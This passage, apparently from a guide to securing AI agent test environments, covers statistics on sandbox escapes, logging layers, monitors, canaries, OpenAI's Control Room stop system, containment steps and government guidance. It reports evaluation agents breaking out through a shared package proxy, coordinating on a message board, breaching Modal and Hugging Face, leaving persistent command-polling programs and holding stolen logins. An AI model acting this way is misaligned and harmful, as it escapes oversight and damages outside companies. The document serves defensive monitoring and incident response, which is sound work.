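Bounding the rate at 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. At the Zero Energy median of 15.4 hours per run, that would be more than five years of running time. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a large developer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs, and at that rate about 141 of them would have contained a crossing.

Anthropic found six, or about one in 23,500. That average is not very informative, because all six came from the environment at Irregular that was online by mistake. The rate in that environment must have been higher, and the clean runs elsewhere are not evidence of how agents behave on an open network.

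Shared services cause a more serious problem for the calculation because they let one run change the chances of the next. Suppose the 3,000 runs are split into 30 batches of 100, each with a shared package server. If one agent's discovery can spread through the server to the other 99, a batch is closer to one trial than to a hundred. Thirty clean batches would leave the upper limit on the rate of bad batches as high as 9.5%, and a single bad batch could give a hundred agents a way out.

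The chance of a crossing can also rise over time. Agents first wrote a file to OpenAI's package proxy on 20 April and first reached the internet through it on 26 May. Clean runs between those dates were poor evidence that later runs would be clean, because later agents could read what earlier ones had learned. Rebuilding the proxy in July did not make runs independent again. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new message board came from a model that had trained while the old board existed.

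A run may also look clean because the monitoring missed a crossing. If the monitoring catches half of all crossings, 3,000 apparently clean runs put an upper bound of 0.2% on the true rate, not 0.1%. The count starts again whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

Clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a new environment is safe, especially for long tasks. An hour of deliberate attacks on the package server may reveal more than a thousand ordinary runs in which no agent had a reason to attack it.

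### What to log and when to alert someone

The logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them, so software outside the sandbox has to write them. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the US agencies' guide lists the model, the harness, the host and the network as the layers to watch. The agencies also want operators to use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, so that others can catch what one misses.

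In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of Mitiga objects that the list leaves out identity, meaning the logins and access tokens an agent uses. Mitiga sells security services, but the July events support his objection, because the alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents came from unusual requests involving logins. The table therefore adds identity as a fifth layer.

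| Layer | What to record | Events that should alert a person |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, replies and written reasoning | The agent decides that a system is real or out of scope, and carries on |
| Harness | Tool calls, results, approvals and refusals | The agent tries to read another run's data or the harness's own files |
| Host | New processes, accounts and changes of privilege | The agent's code gains rights that the builder did not grant |
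| Network | Connections and name lookups, including refused ones | A connection to an unlisted address succeeds, or a scan leaves the target network |
| Identity | Logins, new accounts and new keys, as recorded by the service that accepts them | Two runs use the same login, or a new administrator appears |

The log should include refused actions because they show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded. The US agencies ask operators to keep them, with trustworthy timestamps, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a summary of an article that an identity-security firm sponsored. But not every refused connection should trigger an alert, because an agent that tries to install a missing package will produce dozens of them.

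Canaries give clearer signals. A canary is a decoy, such as a login or file that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it suggests that an agent has gone where it shouldn't. The Vanguard USA lists canaries among the agencies' suggestions, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. In a security test, canaries have to sit outside the agent's scope, because using a decoy login on the practice target would be part of the agent's job.

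A second model usually monitors the model layer by reading the transcript. OpenAI describes a monitor that looks at the whole session rather than single actions, and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. This suits security work, where whether it is acceptable to scan a port or try a password can depend on the context.

OpenAI estimates that such monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to generate output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools.

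False alarms take up staff time. If ten of 10,000 runs contain a crossing, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean runs will raise about 109 alerts, of which only nine are real. Checking them all at half an hour each will take about 55 hours. People who see eleven false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alerts, so it makes sense to page someone at night only for the most serious events and leave the rest for the next morning.

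### Running with fewer safeguards

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and classifiers block others. An evaluator who leaves these safeguards in place can't tell whether a model was unable to attack a system or refused to. Developers and AISI therefore switch them off to measure a model's full capability. This is reasonable, but it puts the model most likely to do damage in the test environment, where a mistake in the network settings matters most.

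OpenAI later estimated how much its safeguards would have helped in July. The test that had shown far fewer attacks on outside systems under the Codex harness also showed that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky tool calls, on some of the July transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

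Monitoring the agents' written reasoning might have made the biggest difference. OpenAI says the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Before the incident, the company monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

All of these figures are OpenAI's own estimates, made after the incident. The company already knew about the incident when it improved the monitor for its review of past runs, so the monitor should find that incident more easily than a new one. A hundredfold reduction would also leave some attacks. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredth of that is seven, and seven agents who shared their discoveries might have been enough to carry out the attack.

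An earlier alert would not have prevented all the harm. Agents had been online since early on 8 July and broke into a customer's application on Modal the next morning, about two days before they reached Hugging Face's systems. Someone also has to act on an alert before it can protect anyone, as OpenAI's response in June had shown.

Refusals and classifiers change what a test measures, so there is a case for switching them off. Monitoring, logging, a stated scope and a stop button barely affect what a model can do, and they should stay on in every run. If a test needs both an unrestricted model and the open internet, splitting it is usually better. Evaluators can measure full capability on a closed range and use the restricted model for the parts that need the internet.

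### Who decides to stop

Under a rule OpenAI published in August, staff are paged at any hour for the most severe alerts and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had let a suspicious run continue, whereas under the new rule they would have had to show that it was harmless.

During the September incident, according to Diario TI, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert counted as severe, the run went on for roughly two hours longer than the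 rule allowed.

Detection worked well in that case, so the delay came from a broken mechanism and an unclear decision. A builder can reduce the confusion by giving everyone on duty the authority to stop any run without asking, and by promising not to blame them for a false alarm. Restarting a run should be harder, and the person who wants the results shouldn't be able to do it alone. In the US guide, the agencies recommend that training and tests start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

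Software should sometimes stop a run without waiting for a person. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from a NIST workshop that agent failures may develop faster than people can react. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it has paged don't respond. A simple harness can pause the run at once and wait for a person to release it. A false alarm then delays the run, but no work is lost if the sandbox can resume where it stopped.

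### OpenAI's Control Room

After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models' output in research-cluster runs that could execute code. Such a broad stop is effective but also halts many runs with nothing wrong. On 9 November, the company announced Control Room, a central system for stopping individual jobs. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

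It works as follows, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026):

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation, and the job requests a unique number from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must be linked to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
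3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and generates output only if the answer is yes.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The check is in the engine because researchers write their own job code and change it often, so a stop button in that code might not work when someone needs it. Far fewer versions of the engine exist, and every request passes through one. The 35-second delay comes from a cache that stores recent permissions briefly so the system can handle the number of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

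If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models and would soon cover the rest. The company also searches continuously for models running outside the system. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs involving the family of models behind the attack were shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down too.

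The design seems sound, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many interventions were false alarms. CIOL also points out that the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. If detection takes 15 minutes, as in September, and the decision takes the full 30 minutes, the halt accounts for about 1% of the total time.

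An evaluator who rents a commercial model can build a small version of this by giving each run its own token for the relay between the harness and the model's provider. The relay rejects cancelled tokens.

### What a halt leaves running

Stopping the model prevents new decisions but doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. CIOL notes that a job's process may continue after Control Room cuts off its model output. In a security test, a scan could keep contacting machines for another hour. In July, OpenAI's agents installed a program on Hugging Face's workers that kept checking for new commands, and cutting off the model would not have removed it.

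The operator therefore has to stop the network and the sandbox as well. With the gateway from the earlier live-target example and two Docker containers, it takes two commands:

```
nft insert rule inet scope forward drop
docker pause agent-0417 target-0417
```

The first runs on the gateway and puts a rule that discards all traffic ahead of the other rules, so it also cuts connections that are already open. The second runs on the sandbox host and freezes the programs in both containers without deleting their memory or files. The operator then cancels every login the agent had or might have found. If the agent controls a machine on a client's network, only the client can cut it off, so the operator needs the client's phone number before the test begins.

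Containing one machine may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the NIST workshop's concern that an agent with access to several connected services can keep acting through them after its host is isolated. The US guide also recommends pausing similar runs if the incident is serious, since they may contain the same flaw and agents may have shared what they found.

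All of this is worth practising. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to every system and ceased all activity. The drill should involve several agents working together. For a security sandbox, a useful version is to start a harmless program that contacts the practice target once a second, stop the run, and measure how long the contacts continue.

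### Evidence, notification and restart

Responders may need a compromised sandbox to find out what happened, though they often want to delete it at once. Rerunning the test can't replace a record of the original run, because the agent may behave differently the next time. Evaluators who use Inspect should learn, before an incident, how to turn off its automatic cleanup. The US agencies recommend keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the environment and protected logs for as long as investigators need them.

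Responders should copy the evidence before they clean up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that its agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts. Repairing a system piece by piece is risky when there is this much to remove. Clubic reports that the US agencies advise rebuilding affected environments from verified copies and looking for anything the agent may have left behind to regain access.

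An operator can start notifying affected companies before its investigation ends. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and seen OpenAI's server name while investigating its own incident. The exchange connected two incidents that the companies had been investigating separately. A first notice should therefore include the times in UTC, the addresses the agent used, the logins it held and someone to call, even if the operator can't yet explain what happened. The operator should also notify the makers of any flawed software and the companies that issued stolen logins.

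Companies have often been slow to detect or report incidents. The TechRadar article says that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police in Philadelphia, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Better monitoring would also help the victims, because an operator can report an incident only after noticing it.

Before restarting, the operator repeats the pre-run checks, including the test of the stop mechanism, and adds a check for whatever failed. After the September incident, OpenAI disconnected the models from the internet before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Insider.

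### What the two government guides ask for

The US guide contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Its title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies expect such agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

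The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss falls short of this but carries a foreseeable risk of it. The agencies treat the actions of an agent hijacked by hostile text as instructed, so the definition excludes them. This distinction may help researchers who study why agents misbehave, but it is little use during an incident, when responders may not know whether the agent read hostile text. They should stop the run before they classify the incident.

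The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of what AI can do in cyber security, especially tests with reduced safeguards or access to code execution and networks. Its key actions are to work out how agents could misuse their access, limit permissions and use short-lived logins, test the emergency shutdown, and learn from incidents. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model, which a builder might be tempted to do after seeing OpenAI's hundredfold figure.

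| Recommendation | Where it appears | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access that the task needs | Both guides | AISI's agents had open internet access; OpenAI's shared a proxy that could reach the internet |
| Test the shutdown before relying on it | Australian guide | OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September |
| Stop the agents if monitoring fails | US guide | Control Room refuses requests when Control Room itself is down; monitors need the same rule |
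| Have senior leaders accept the risk before a restart | US guide | OpenAI restarted tests in July while the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board |
| Report near-misses as well as incidents | US guide, voluntarily | OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity in May and June only after the attack |

The measures in the two guides overlap a good deal, and none is unusual. In most of the 2026 failures, the operators had either left out familiar measures or not tested them under realistic conditions.

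### Acceptance checklist

An environment is ready for its first run when the evaluator can confirm each of these points:

- A reference solution works through the agent's own tools, or the task carries a label saying that nobody has solved it.
- Forbidden connections and name lookups fail from inside the sandbox, and the attempts appear in a log outside it.
- The flag is new for this run and exists only on the target.
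- Runs share no service that one can change and another can observe.
- Someone has tried to get out through every permitted service since the last change to the environment.
- The agent can report a broken task and stop.
- The run can't start or continue if a check fails or a monitor goes silent.
- A named person is on duty, may stop the run without asking, and knows which alerts require it.
- In a drill, the operator has cut off the model, the network, the running programs and the logins, and measured how long each took.
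- The operator can preserve the sandbox and logs, and has contact details for everyone the agent could affect.
- A senior person who knows about earlier warnings has accepted the remaining risk in writing.
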